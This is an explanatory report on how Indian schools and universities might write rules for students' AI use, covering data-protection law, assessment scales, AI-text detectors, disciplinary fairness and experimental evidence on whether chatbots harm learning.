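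The main national rules on copying in universities are the University Grants Commission's 2018 plagiarism regulations. They base penalties on how much of a thesis matches existing text, with no penalty for a match of up to 10%. A chatbot usually composes new sentences, so a thesis it wrote could easily pass. The commission was working on guidelines for generative AI in research in August 2026, according to SuperKalam's *Draft Rules on Generative AI in Research* (2026), a guide for people preparing for competitive examinations. It does not seem to have issued a final version.

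Some institutions have already acted on their own. Shiv Nadar Institution of Eminence's *Policy on the Use of Generative AI in Teaching and Learning* (2024) applies to faculty and staff as well as students. At Osmania University in Hyderabad, faculty were running plagiarism checks on PhD theses drafted with AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OU Warns PhD Students Using AI Tools For Theses, Cites Plagiarism Risk* (2026), though such checks have the weakness just described. Pathways World School in Gurgaon, near Delhi, announced its own framework in a paid press release in Business Standard, *Pathways World School Gurgaon Sets New Direction for Responsible AI in Education* (2026). The school presented the framework as an alternative to "a blanket ban and no guidance at all".

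The courts have dealt only with examinations. In late 2026 the Delhi High Court ruled against four engineering students at Delhi Technological University who had used AI to get answers. The university had cancelled all their end-of-term papers, given them F grades and made them register again for every subject the next year, according to NYOOOZ's *Delhi High Court backs DTU penalties after four students used AI* (2026). The court held that using AI justifies a stricter punishment than having a phone, Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Using AI Tools During Exams Undermines Fairness, Justifies Stricter Punishment*. *Using AI tools including ChatGPT to answer exam questions is unfair means* (Hindustan Times, 2026) gives the court's reason, which was that AI users gain an undue advantage over candidates who rely on their own knowledge. That reasoning is harder to apply to homework, where a teacher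 may have told everyone to use a chatbot.

### What the law requires for children's data

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 treats everyone under 18 as a child, which includes nearly all school pupils. Before an organisation processes a child's personal data, it must obtain verifiable consent from a parent. It may not track children, monitor their behaviour, target advertising at them or process their data in ways likely to harm their well-being. The maximum penalty for breaking these provisions is 2 billion rupees.

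Under the government's rules of November 2025, an organisation verifying parental consent must check that the person claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult. It can use identity details it already holds, details the parent supplies, or a digital token from an authorised service such as the government's DigiLocker.

Schools have a partial exemption. They need no parental consent, and they may track and monitor pupils, as long as they do so for their own educational activities or for the pupils' safety. A school could therefore record attendance or follow a pupil's progress through a mathematics app.

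The exemption covers educational institutions but not the companies that sell them software. If a chatbot company handles pupils' data only on the school's instructions, the school remains responsible and can probably rely on its exemption. But if pupils open their own accounts at home, or the company uses their chats to train its models, the company is acting for its own purposes and would probably need consent from each pupil's parent. Neither a court nor the new data protection board seems to have settled this.

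The duties on children's data begin in mid-May 2027, 18 months after the rules were published. The CBSE plans to make AI compulsory in Class 9 in April 2027, so schools choosing tools for the new subject should already check whether the supplier will comply. A written rule for pupils can't replace that check, because pupils can't negotiate contracts with software companies.

### Which tasks?

Whether AI use counts as cheating depends on the task. Basu (2026), in *When AI becomes part of academic work, what counts as cheating?*, contrasts using AI to correct grammar with asking it for a whole essay, and using it to find an error in code with submitting a program the student can't explain. A rule such as "use AI responsibly" doesn't help students tell these uses apart.

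The London School of Economics (LSE) lets departments choose between no authorised use, limited use and full use of generative AI. Even where no use is authorised, LSE's *School position on generative AI* allows students to run grammar and spelling checks unless their department objects. The exception is sensible because word processors now include these checks, so a student could otherwise break the rule without noticing.

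The AI Assessment Scale has finer steps. Mike Perkins, Leon Furze, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh developed it for teachers to set the permitted use of AI separately for each assessment. Perkins, Roe and Furze revised it in 2024, and the current version has five levels:

1. **No AI.** Students work without AI under controlled conditions.
2. **AI planning.** They may use AI to prepare, for example to brainstorm or outline, but then work on their own.
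3. **AI collaboration.** They may use AI to help with drafting and revising, and must evaluate and change what it produces.
4. **Full AI.** They may use it for any part of the task and are responsible for directing it well.
5. **AI exploration.** They use AI to attempt something new, perhaps a problem that neither they nor the teacher knows how to solve.

A higher level isn't better, because the right level depends on what the teacher wants to assess. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can structure an argument should choose level 1, while one who wants them to criticise a chatbot's account of a famine might choose level 4. The original version also had a separate level for editing, which suits schools because using a chatbot to correct a finished draft is a much smaller step than using it to write one.

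Thomas Corbin, Phillip Dawson and Danny Liu criticised this kind of scheme in *Talk is cheap* (2025). They distinguish changes that only tell students what to do from changes to the assessment itself. At home, a pupil at level 2 can ask AI for an outline and then for the whole essay. The teacher can't tell which from the finished text, so the limit restricts only the pupils who choose to follow it, and honest pupils may get lower marks as a result.

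The objection holds for unsupervised work that counts towards a grade. The revised scale partly answers it by requiring controlled conditions at level 1, but schools still can't police the line between levels 2 and 3 when students work at home. New South Wales, in Australia, has instead changed the assessment, allowing schools to set only one take-home task for the state's final school certificate, worth at most 15% of the school-based marks (NSW Department of Education, *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments*, 2026). School-based marks make up half of the total, so unsupervised work can contribute at most 7.5% of a student's final mark.

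The objection is weaker for ordinary homework. A pupil who wants to learn mathematics can benefit from advice on when a chatbot will help her and when it will do the exercise for her, even if nobody checks whether she follows it. Such a rule serves as guidance, and a school should be honest that it can't enforce it.

### Which ages and which tools?

The United Arab Emirates bans generative AI for pupils under 13 or below Year 7, according to Education Middle East's *UAE issues new AI guidelines for schools, use for under-13 students*. The ministry wanted to protect learning based on interaction, creativity and independent skills. In India, experts quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI in Classrooms* (2026) have also called for age-specific rules for language teaching, so that AI supports pupils' writing without replacing it.

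A fixed age limit is easy to understand, but the risk also depends on the task. A 12-year-old who asks for another example of a fraction problem is probably at less risk than a 16-year-old who has a chatbot write an essay. Still, younger children have more basic skills left to learn and are worse at spotting errors, so stricter rules for them seem reasonable. An Indian school could let only the teacher operate a chatbot up to Class 5, allow supervised use in Classes 6 to 8, and set the rules by task from Class 9. That would also fit the CBSE's curriculum, which introduces AI in Class 6.

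Schools also need a list of permitted tools, because a pupil can't tell where a company stores her data. *Ready or not* (2026), a study by New Zealand's Education Review Office, the government agency that reviews schools, describes tools that two Australian states have built. New South Wales has a chatbot that keeps data in Australia, and its student version is meant to encourage critical thinking rather than give direct answers. Queensland's Corella will be open to pupils in Years 7 to 12 with their parents' consent.

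Few Indian schools could build anything similar, but a state or national board could. Until one does, a short list of tools that the school has checked is more realistic. The school should also make sure that a free version is enough for any task it sets, or pupils whose parents pay for a better model will have an advantage.

### What must pupils disclose and keep?

Most examination boards that permit AI require pupils to declare it, and some are strict about what pupils must declare. In Ireland, pupils may brainstorm with AI for coursework in their final school examinations but must quote anything it generates. Irish Examiner's *Students copying AI material could lose all marks in Leaving Cert coursework* opens with a warning that offenders could lose all marks in a subject, but the examinations commission's wording, quoted later in the article, limits the loss to the coursework component.

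Cambridge International's guidance shows how hard it is to write consistent rules. Its *Generative AI in coursework* tells pupils to acknowledge all use of AI, including its use to plan a project. But its *How far can candidates make use of AI in their coursework* lists only two acceptable uses, initial research and brief quotation for discussion, and advises against any others. A candidate can't tell from these whether planning an essay with a chatbot is acceptable if she declares it or not acceptable at all.

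A declaration of AI use should take a minute to fill in and ask for facts, such as the name of the tool, what the pupil asked it to do, and what she changed as a result. If the form asks only whether pupils used AI "inappropriately", nearly everyone will tick "no". Pupils will also soon stop declaring permitted use if they lose marks for it.

Under its *AI Use Policy for Written Assessments* (2026), the Al-Mahdi Institute, a college of Islamic studies in Birmingham, England, requires a disclosure form with every essay and doesn't mark the essay until the form is complete. It also advises students to keep drafts, notes and outlines in case questions arise. A student could ask a chatbot to invent a messy first draft, but handwritten notes from a lesson the teacher attended are harder to fake. Drafts also protect honest students, who may otherwise struggle to prove that they wrote their own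 work.

### Can software detect AI writing?

Detectors estimate how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. A false positive, where the detector flags a text that a person wrote, can do more harm than failing to flag a machine-written text because it leads to a false accusation.

The best-known warning about AI detectors comes from Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023), who ran seven of them on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written, compared with roughly 5% of essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors at the time relied on predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple sentences. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share wrongly flagged fell to about 12%.

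Newer detectors can be much better. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several on nearly 2,000 passages written by people and on AI-written counterparts. The best detector, from the company Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages and still worked well on AI text that software had disguised. The passages included news articles, novels and product reviews, but not essays by teenagers writing in English as a second or third language. Indian schools would need a test on such essays before they could rely on the result.

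If each pupil in a class of 40 writes ten essays a year, the class produces 400. Even if every pupil is honest, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays will flag about four a year, and the teacher can't tell these from real cases by looking at the score. At 0.1%, there would be about one false alarm every two and a half years.

If a school allows AI for correcting grammar, a high score from even a better detector may show only that the pupil followed the rule. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority, which runs that country's school qualifications, cautions schools against relying on detectors alone, according to ERO. It recommends well-designed tasks, supervision and the teacher's judgement as well.

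Teachers can also misjudge whether a student used AI. Peter Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to psychology examinations at the University of Reading in England, and 94% went undetected. The markers may hardly have known their students. A schoolteacher who sees the same pupils every day has a better chance of detecting AI use, mainly because she can talk to them.

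### What happens after a suspected breach?

A fair procedure starts with a conversation about the work. The teacher explains what caused the concern, looks at the notes and drafts, and asks the pupil to explain a few passages. For example, ThePrint reports that a Class 8 girl in Ghaziabad, near Delhi, handed in holiday homework on the history of warriors that ChatGPT had written. When her teacher asked what some of the difficult words meant, the girl didn't know.

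That is strong evidence, but a shy pupil can also freeze when a teacher questions her. It would be fairer to let her try again the next day, with a second teacher present, before recording a breach.

The Delhi High Court has also weighed the proof of cheating as well as the severity of the penalty. In a case that didn't involve AI, Jasmeet Singh, the judge who heard the Delhi Technological University case, set aside Delhi University's decision to cancel a whole semester's papers for a law student accused of cheating. He found the penalty disproportionate because the university hadn't proved, "even on preponderance of probability" (more likely than not), that the student had used the material to copy, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi HC reduces punishment against DU law student accused of cheating*. A detector score alone would be unlikely to meet even that standard if the detector makes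 many mistakes with writers like the accused.

British universities seem to find this difficult. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed procedures at all 140 of them and found growing reliance on declarations, oral examinations and students' admissions of misconduct, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Relying on confessions is especially worrying in schools, where a frightened 14-year-old may confess just to end the meeting.

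For a first offence, the penalty can be mild. Lewis School's *AI Policy for Students* (2026), from a British language school, lists doing the work again, a talk about the problem, a record of the incident and, if needed, the normal disciplinary procedure. The whole policy is in simple English, as many longer policies could be. England's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026) also asks schools to state the consequences clearly in advance.

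Schools should also look after pupils suspected of breaking the rules. Basu reports that a second-year student at IIT Bombay died in September 2026 after he was found using a phone in an examination. The institute said he had uploaded the question paper to ChatGPT and that it had taken no disciplinary action. This short news account can't explain his death, but schools can still make sure that anyone under suspicion has a trusted adult to talk to the same day.

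### What may teachers do with AI?

Teachers told QS I-GAUGE that they wanted protocols for their own use of AI too. The most urgent one concerns pupils' data, which many of the teachers in JanAI's survey had entered into AI tools. A rule can forbid entering pupils' data into anything but approved systems. It should explicitly mention AI detectors, because a teacher who pastes an essay with the pupil's name on it into a free detector is sharing that pupil's data.

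Rules for marking are harder to write. Parents who spoke to ERO broadly supported using AI to find patterns in achievement data, but did not want it to assess individual children. Only 23% of school leaders in the study had a policy on teachers' use of AI in assessment, and staff said existing policies rarely specified whether they could use it for marking or feedback. A reasonable rule would let teachers draft questions and comments with AI but require them to read each piece of work and decide the mark themselves. Teachers should also tell pupils when AI helped with the feedback, because they will find it hard to demand openness from a class if they hide their own use.

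### A Class 9 history essay

Suppose a teacher asks 40 pupils for 400 words on why the French Revolution began. She wants to know whether they can choose causes and connect them in an argument. The example rule below uses ideas from several of the policies above.

| Stage | What AI may do | What the pupil does |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Explain unfamiliar terms and suggest questions to look up | Takes every fact from the textbook or another named source and notes the page |
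| Outline | Comment on an outline the pupil has already written | Keeps the first outline and marks any changes |
| Draft | Nothing | Writes by hand in class, with one page of notes |
| Correction | Point out spelling and grammar mistakes, without rewriting sentences | Corrects the draft in another colour and hands in both versions |
| Oral check | Nothing | Answers two questions about her own argument |

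Each pupil adds a line to the essay saying how they used AI, such as "I asked Gemini what the Estates-General was and had it check my spelling". A pupil who used no AI says so, and neither answer affects the mark.

The teacher supervises the draft because it is the only stage that fully tests the skill she cares about. She can't enforce the limits on research and the outline. A pupil could have a chatbot write the whole essay at home, but would then have to memorise 400 words and defend them afterwards, and would probably learn something about the Revolution by doing so.

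The correction stage helps pupils who are still learning English. Çelik (2026) argues in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies* that AI use by second-language writers is a question of learning, which a choice between "permitted" and "cheating" misses. Under this rule, a pupil who keeps confusing "was" and "were" finds out and fixes the mistake herself. She might never notice it if the chatbot returned a polished essay.

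Two-minute oral checks for 40 pupils would take 80 minutes, or two whole lessons. The teacher could instead check ten pupils chosen at random for each essay, which would take 20 minutes. With four essays a year, each pupil would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of being checked at least once, and pupils wouldn't know in advance which essays they would be checked on.

None of the stages requires a device. A pupil without a phone can look up terms in the textbook and swap drafts with a classmate to find mistakes. So the rule would work in a government school with no computer room, although pupils with a good chatbot at home would still get faster help.

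### Do rules work in practice?

The most detailed evidence comes from the New Zealand study. ERO surveyed 1,587 students, 859 teachers, 472 school leaders and 889 parents in early 2026, and visited eight schools. Three in four students used AI for schoolwork, but only 31% of leaders said their school had a policy on students' use of AI for learning. Another 33% said their school was developing one.

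The qualifications authority requires secondary schools to cover AI in their assessment policies. Among leaders of these schools, 77% had a policy on students' use of AI in assessment, and nearly all the rest were writing one. Only 46% had a policy on students' use of AI for learning, which nobody requires. The same leaders answered both questions, so the gap suggests that a requirement leads schools to write rules, although examinations would have given them a reason to write rules for assessment anyway. If the CBSE required its affiliates to have a policy, most would probably produce one.

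In American schools that have an AI policy, 6% of teachers call it clear, according to the AI Index. Just half of American middle and high schools have a policy, according to Constantin. If teachers are spread evenly between schools with and without one, about 3% of all teachers have a policy they consider clear. Among students, 47% said they had wanted to use AI for a task but weren't sure whether they were allowed to.

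Students in New Zealand described one likely cause. They generally understood the rules for assessments, but what they could do in class depended on the teacher, sometimes within the same subject. Policies also tended to focus on what students must not do, with less guidance on good uses. England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, warned in *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) that some students may submit coursework without ever having discussed the limits with a teacher. A school could easily test its own policy by giving teachers and pupils the same five examples of AI use and comparing their answers.

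It is less certain that clear rules change what pupils do. In a New Zealand study, two in five secondary students admitted using AI in assessments in ways they knew they shouldn't, even though most of their schools had rules. This doesn't prove that rules fail, because the study doesn't show how many would have done it without them. Clearer rules could even raise the figure, because more pupils would know when they were breaking one.

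One study, *The AI Assessment Scale (AIAS) in action* (2024) by Furze, Perkins, Roe and MacVaugh, did report improvements after a pilot of their scale at British University Vietnam. Misconduct cases involving AI fell, students' attainment rose by 5.9% and the module pass rate rose by a third. But the pilot had no comparison group, and the university changed its assessments along with its rules. Misconduct cases would fall anyway if the new rules allowed what had previously counted as cheating. Marks may also have risen more because AI helped with the work than because students learned more. The researchers who reported the results had also designed the scale.

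No published study seems to have randomly assigned schools to adopt clear rules and measured how pupils behaved or what they learned. The CBSE could run such a study fairly easily. It could write a model policy, invite 200 schools to use it, and give it to a random half a year before the others. An anonymous survey at the end of that year would show whether pupils used AI differently, and an essay written in class without AI would show whether they had learned more.

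## Does relying on AI weaken students' independent thinking?

Several experiments have found that people learn less when a chatbot does their practice for them. People who use it for hints or explanations seem to lose little, and sometimes they learn more. Nobody has yet shown that AI damages a general ability to think, although many readers will interpret the worry expressed by 78% of Indian faculty that way.

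### What the worry could mean

Suppose a student has a chatbot solve ten homework problems on probability. She could learn less about probability than if she had solved them herself, and get less practice at reasoning, including at working out what to do when she is stuck. She could also think she understands the topic because the finished answers look clear. After years of this, she could become worse at thinking, even about subjects where she never used AI.

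An hour-long experiment can test whether a student learned the probability material, whether she gave up sooner and whether she misjudged herself. Testing for a loss of general ability would take years, and researchers would have to give her problems to solve unaided in subjects she hadn't studied with AI.

The mechanism behind all of these is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. People do this whenever they write a shopping list, and it usually does no harm because they don't need to remember the list later. But the teacher already knows the answers to homework, so the work is useful only for its effect on the student.

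Effort helps students learn partly because recalling a method makes it easier to recall next time, and partly because a failed attempt shows them what they haven't understood. Some teachers use failed attempts deliberately in an approach called productive failure, where students try a problem before they are taught the method. *DIY productive failure* describes a trial in a large university biology course, where the approach improved performance even compared with a well-tested form of active teaching. Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, acknowledges in its evidence review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that AI can hold back higher-order thinking when it lets students bypass "the necessary struggle".

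A good mark on work done with AI doesn't show that a student has learned anything. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) compares such results to cramming, where a student does well in a test the next morning but soon forgets the material. The most relevant experiments are those that test people after taking the AI away.

### One model, two chatbots

The best-known of these took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about fifty classes, with nearly a thousand pupils in total, to three groups. They described the study in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

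Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. During practice, one group had only notes and textbooks. A second had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The third had a tutor chatbot built on the same model, but with much longer instructions.

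One problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil asked the plain chatbot for the answer, it would typically give her the whole solution. The tutor's instructions included the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but the tutor was never supposed to give a pupil the full solution. Instead, it was supposed to ask what she had tried and, if she hadn't started, what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines. The teachers had also given it a list of common mistakes to watch for, such as taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

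| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Tutor chatbot | 64.5% | 31.7% |

(The chatbot rows add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the score of the group without AI.)

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot was helping. The 17% is a relative fall, equal to 5.4 marks out of 100, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 marks.

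With the tutor, practice scores more than doubled but exam scores hardly changed. The safeguards seem to have prevented the harm without producing a benefit, at least on an exam taken straight after practice.

Bastani and colleagues think the pupils with the plain chatbot mostly copied its answers. When the researchers asked the chatbot for the solutions, it was correct only 51% of the time. If pupils had studied its reasoning, its logical errors should have misled them on the matching exam questions too, but the researchers found no sign of this. Pupils also missed arithmetic slips that they could easily have corrected. In most conversations with the plain chatbot, they pasted in the question or asked for the answer.

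The comparison isn't a perfect test of hints against answers, because the tutor, unlike the plain chatbot, also had the correct solutions to work from. A cleaner experiment would have included a chatbot that had those solutions and gave them out freely. Such a chatbot would also be closer to what pupils have now, since a good chatbot in 2026 rarely gets school mathematics wrong.

### Correct answers on request

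Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot of that kind in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited American adults online to solve fraction problems. Some had an assistant built on GPT-5 that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more alone.

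In the first experiment, the people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, and those who hadn't solved 74%. The researchers point out that this comparison is flawed because the AI group kept more of its weakest members. They had removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, which excluded 26% of the people without AI but only 3% of those with it, since even someone who couldn't do fractions could get three right by asking the assistant.

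Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 667 people, using a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The AI group solved 71% of the questions and the others 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, and is close to the loss in Turkey. Accurate answers therefore don't appear to remove the problem.

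The evidence that people give up sooner is weaker. Participants could skip any problem without penalty. In the flawed first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the other group skipped 11%. In the second, they skipped 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report similar results from a third experiment, on reading comprehension. But their participants were paid the same however well they did, so they had much less reason to keep trying than a student in an exam. Some may also have skipped problems because losing the assistant annoyed them.

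How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. But people chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people themselves. The few who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group that never had one. Neither group used AI, so the people who ignored it were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with.

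### Programmers who learned less

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 points on a scale of 100, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The programmers with AI weren't clearly faster either, since some spent several minutes writing a single question. The largest gap in scores was in finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice.

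Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
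| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people in the bottom row took longest and learned least, so time alone can't explain the results. They spent the extra minutes getting the assistant to repair code they didn't understand. The groups are tiny, though, and people again chose their own methods, so the two at the top may have been curious people who would have done well anyway.

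The study also suggests that rules alone may not stop people from using AI. In an early pilot, 35% of participants told not to use AI used it anyway. After clearer instructions, about a quarter still did.

### When an ordinary chatbot helps

An American experiment had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only half could use AI, including a ChatGPT account already open on their computer. The chatbot had no special safeguards.

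The students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher and wrote somewhat better essays. The test gains are similar in size to the losses in the Turkish and fractions experiments.

How the students used AI could explain much of the contrast. More than half of those allowed to use it asked it to explain concepts, while 29% asked it to draft text. In Turkey, most pupils asked for answers. The tasks also differed. Someone can answer questions about gene editing after reading a good explanation of it, but may still be unable to solve an equation after reading a worked solution to the previous one.

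Contractor and Reyes found that the benefit faded for students who had AI write for them. This fits the other experiments, but only 9% of AI users mainly used it this way. That is roughly seven students, if the experiment's two groups were about equal in size.

The experiment also gave students a fixed amount of time, and they couldn't leave early. At home, a student who finishes an essay in ten minutes can spend the rest of the evening on something else. Much of the harm may come from this lost study time. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with a computer tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions. FutureEd, an education think tank, reported on what seems to be the same research, a June 2026 working paper called "Faster Completion,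 Less Learning". The study is observational, so other changes in students' lives could explain some of the decline, but it covers years of ordinary study, unlike the one-hour experiments.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with adults in which using AI did no detectable harm once participants lost access to it. Less educated participants kept a modest part of their gains. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so the result doesn't show that anyone could do a new task alone.

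### AI tutors against teachers

In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with classroom teaching in a Harvard physics course. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports preliminary results for 194 students. In the first week, half studied a lesson at home with the tutor while the others had a class with an instructor and group work. The groups swapped the next week.

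Students averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the active class. The researchers described the gain from the AI lesson as about double the gain from the class, which implies a starting score of around 2.8. The result is impressive because active classes are usually hard to beat, and lecturers had refined this one for years.

But the tutor was very different from a student's own chatbot account. The team wrote detailed instructions for every lesson and, according to The Hechinger Report, told the tutor to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The experiment also compared one form of help with another, so it can't show whether students who work with the tutor become better or worse at working without help. Kestin himself warned that AI could "undermine learning if we're not careful".

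Longer trials also give some support to the idea that hints are safer than answers. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used Khan Academy's exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set up to coach them without giving answers. Their mathematics improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. The pupils got the exercises and the tutor together, so it isn't clear how much of this small gain came from the AI.

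In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that AI help made students more likely to answer a question correctly after a mistake. The students also worked more slowly, and their gains on a later test were marginal at best. These results are less impressive than Harvard's but may be closer to what an ordinary school should expect.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger gain, of 0.15 standard deviations on an end-of-semester examination, among 770 high-school students learning to program. Both groups had an AI tutor, as Contractor and Reyes explain, but software chose the order of the problems for only one group. The trial is therefore evidence for well-chosen practice, and can't show whether students do better with a chatbot than without one.

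### What about India?

Researchers do not appear to have published results on learning from any trial of a generative AI chatbot in Indian schools, but they have registered at least two such trials. *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (2026), registered in June, concerns revision in government secondary schools in Rajasthan. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2026), registered in August, will measure science scores in junior schools that use a tutoring mode of Google's chatbot.

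Both will be valuable, but they test AI used with a teacher in charge or designed for tutoring. The faculty mainly worry about students using an ordinary chatbot unsupervised at home, so good results from Rajasthan wouldn't refute their concern.

India has strong evidence that a different kind of software helps students learn. In Andhra Pradesh, researchers from the University of Chicago followed 14,000 students at 120 schools from 2023 to 2025. Those who used a program that adjusts lessons to each child's level learned about 2.3 times as much as the others, according to EducationWorld. Such software can help a Class 7 pupil who is still struggling with Class 4 arithmetic. But EducationWorld doesn't describe it as a chatbot, and a program that only sets exercises can't write a pupil's essay for her. The result is a good reason to buy that kind of software, but it has little bearing on ChatGPT.

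The closest evidence from another lower-income country comes from Nigeria, where secondary students spent six weeks in after-school English sessions with a chatbot and a teacher. They then did clearly better on a pen-and-paper test than students who were randomly left out, according to early results quoted in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *More on the AI virtual tutor* (2025). But the students left out got no extra English lessons either, and lessons with a teacher alone might also have helped a good deal.

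*Effectiveness and students’ perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education*, a small study in Sri Lanka, compared two groups of medical students, one of which had a tutor's guidance in using AI. Median scores rose from 4 to 7 in both groups. The guided students improved slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the averages look better than the experiments

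A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. One meta-analysis of 69 studies in schools and universities found that AI had an average effect of 0.7, far larger than any effect in the Tennessee trial. The effect is measured as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.

*Distinguishing performance gains from learning* criticises that figure because the meta-analysis set out to examine learning but reported academic performance. If students can use the chatbot during the final task, a high score may show only that the chatbot is good at the task. The plain chatbot in Turkey would count as a success if it were judged by the scores students earned while using it.

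*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) examined learning separately from productivity, in programming courses. The average effect on learning across ten studies was 0.14, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average could be anything from a modest harm to a fairly large benefit. Results varied widely between studies, possibly because some students could still use AI during the test.

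A further meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference between short and long studies, or between older and newer models. This is mildly reassuring about whether the benefits last, but it doesn't show that the effects are the same, because a meta-analysis can easily miss a difference when it includes few long studies.

### Do students know when they are learning less?

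In Turkey, pupils who used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam but didn't think they had learned less. Pupils who used the AI tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't.

Older learners judged themselves more accurately. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who worked without AI correctly reported learning more. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates who had been allowed to use AI gave estimates of its effect on their scores that were close to the measured effect, while those who had not been allowed to use it overestimated how much it would have changed their scores.

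People sometimes misjudge what they learn with AI. The Turkish result is the most worrying for schools, because a 15-year-old who believes she is learning mathematics by copying solutions has no reason to stop.

### What the brain recordings can show

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most famous study in this debate and one of the weakest. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used neither. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and measured how closely the signals from different areas were linked.

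The ChatGPT users had the weakest links overall, felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions, and the former ChatGPT users still showed weaker links in some frequency bands when they wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues described an accumulating "cognitive debt". In a widely read TIME article, Chow wrote that ChatGPT users "got lazier with each subsequent essay".

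Most of this is unsurprising, since a person who lets ChatGPT write an essay puts less effort into writing it and remembers fewer of its sentences. The recordings are evidence of cognitive offloading while it happens, but they don't show that the person has lost an ability.

Only the fourth session could show a lasting effect, and it had about nine people switching in each direction, if they were split evenly. They also wrote on topics they had already covered. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on Kosmyna's paper, point out that practice could therefore have influenced the results. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80% chance, which requires fewer participants, but 54 would still be few for so many comparisons.

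The number of comparisons is a serious problem. The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes, and at the usual threshold about 50 of 1,000 would look significant by chance. They say they corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell how consistently. Stanković and colleagues also note that weaker links between areas can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. They add that search-engine users could quote their essays about as well as people who had no tools. If relying on any tool built up a debt, the search-engine users should have had some of it too.

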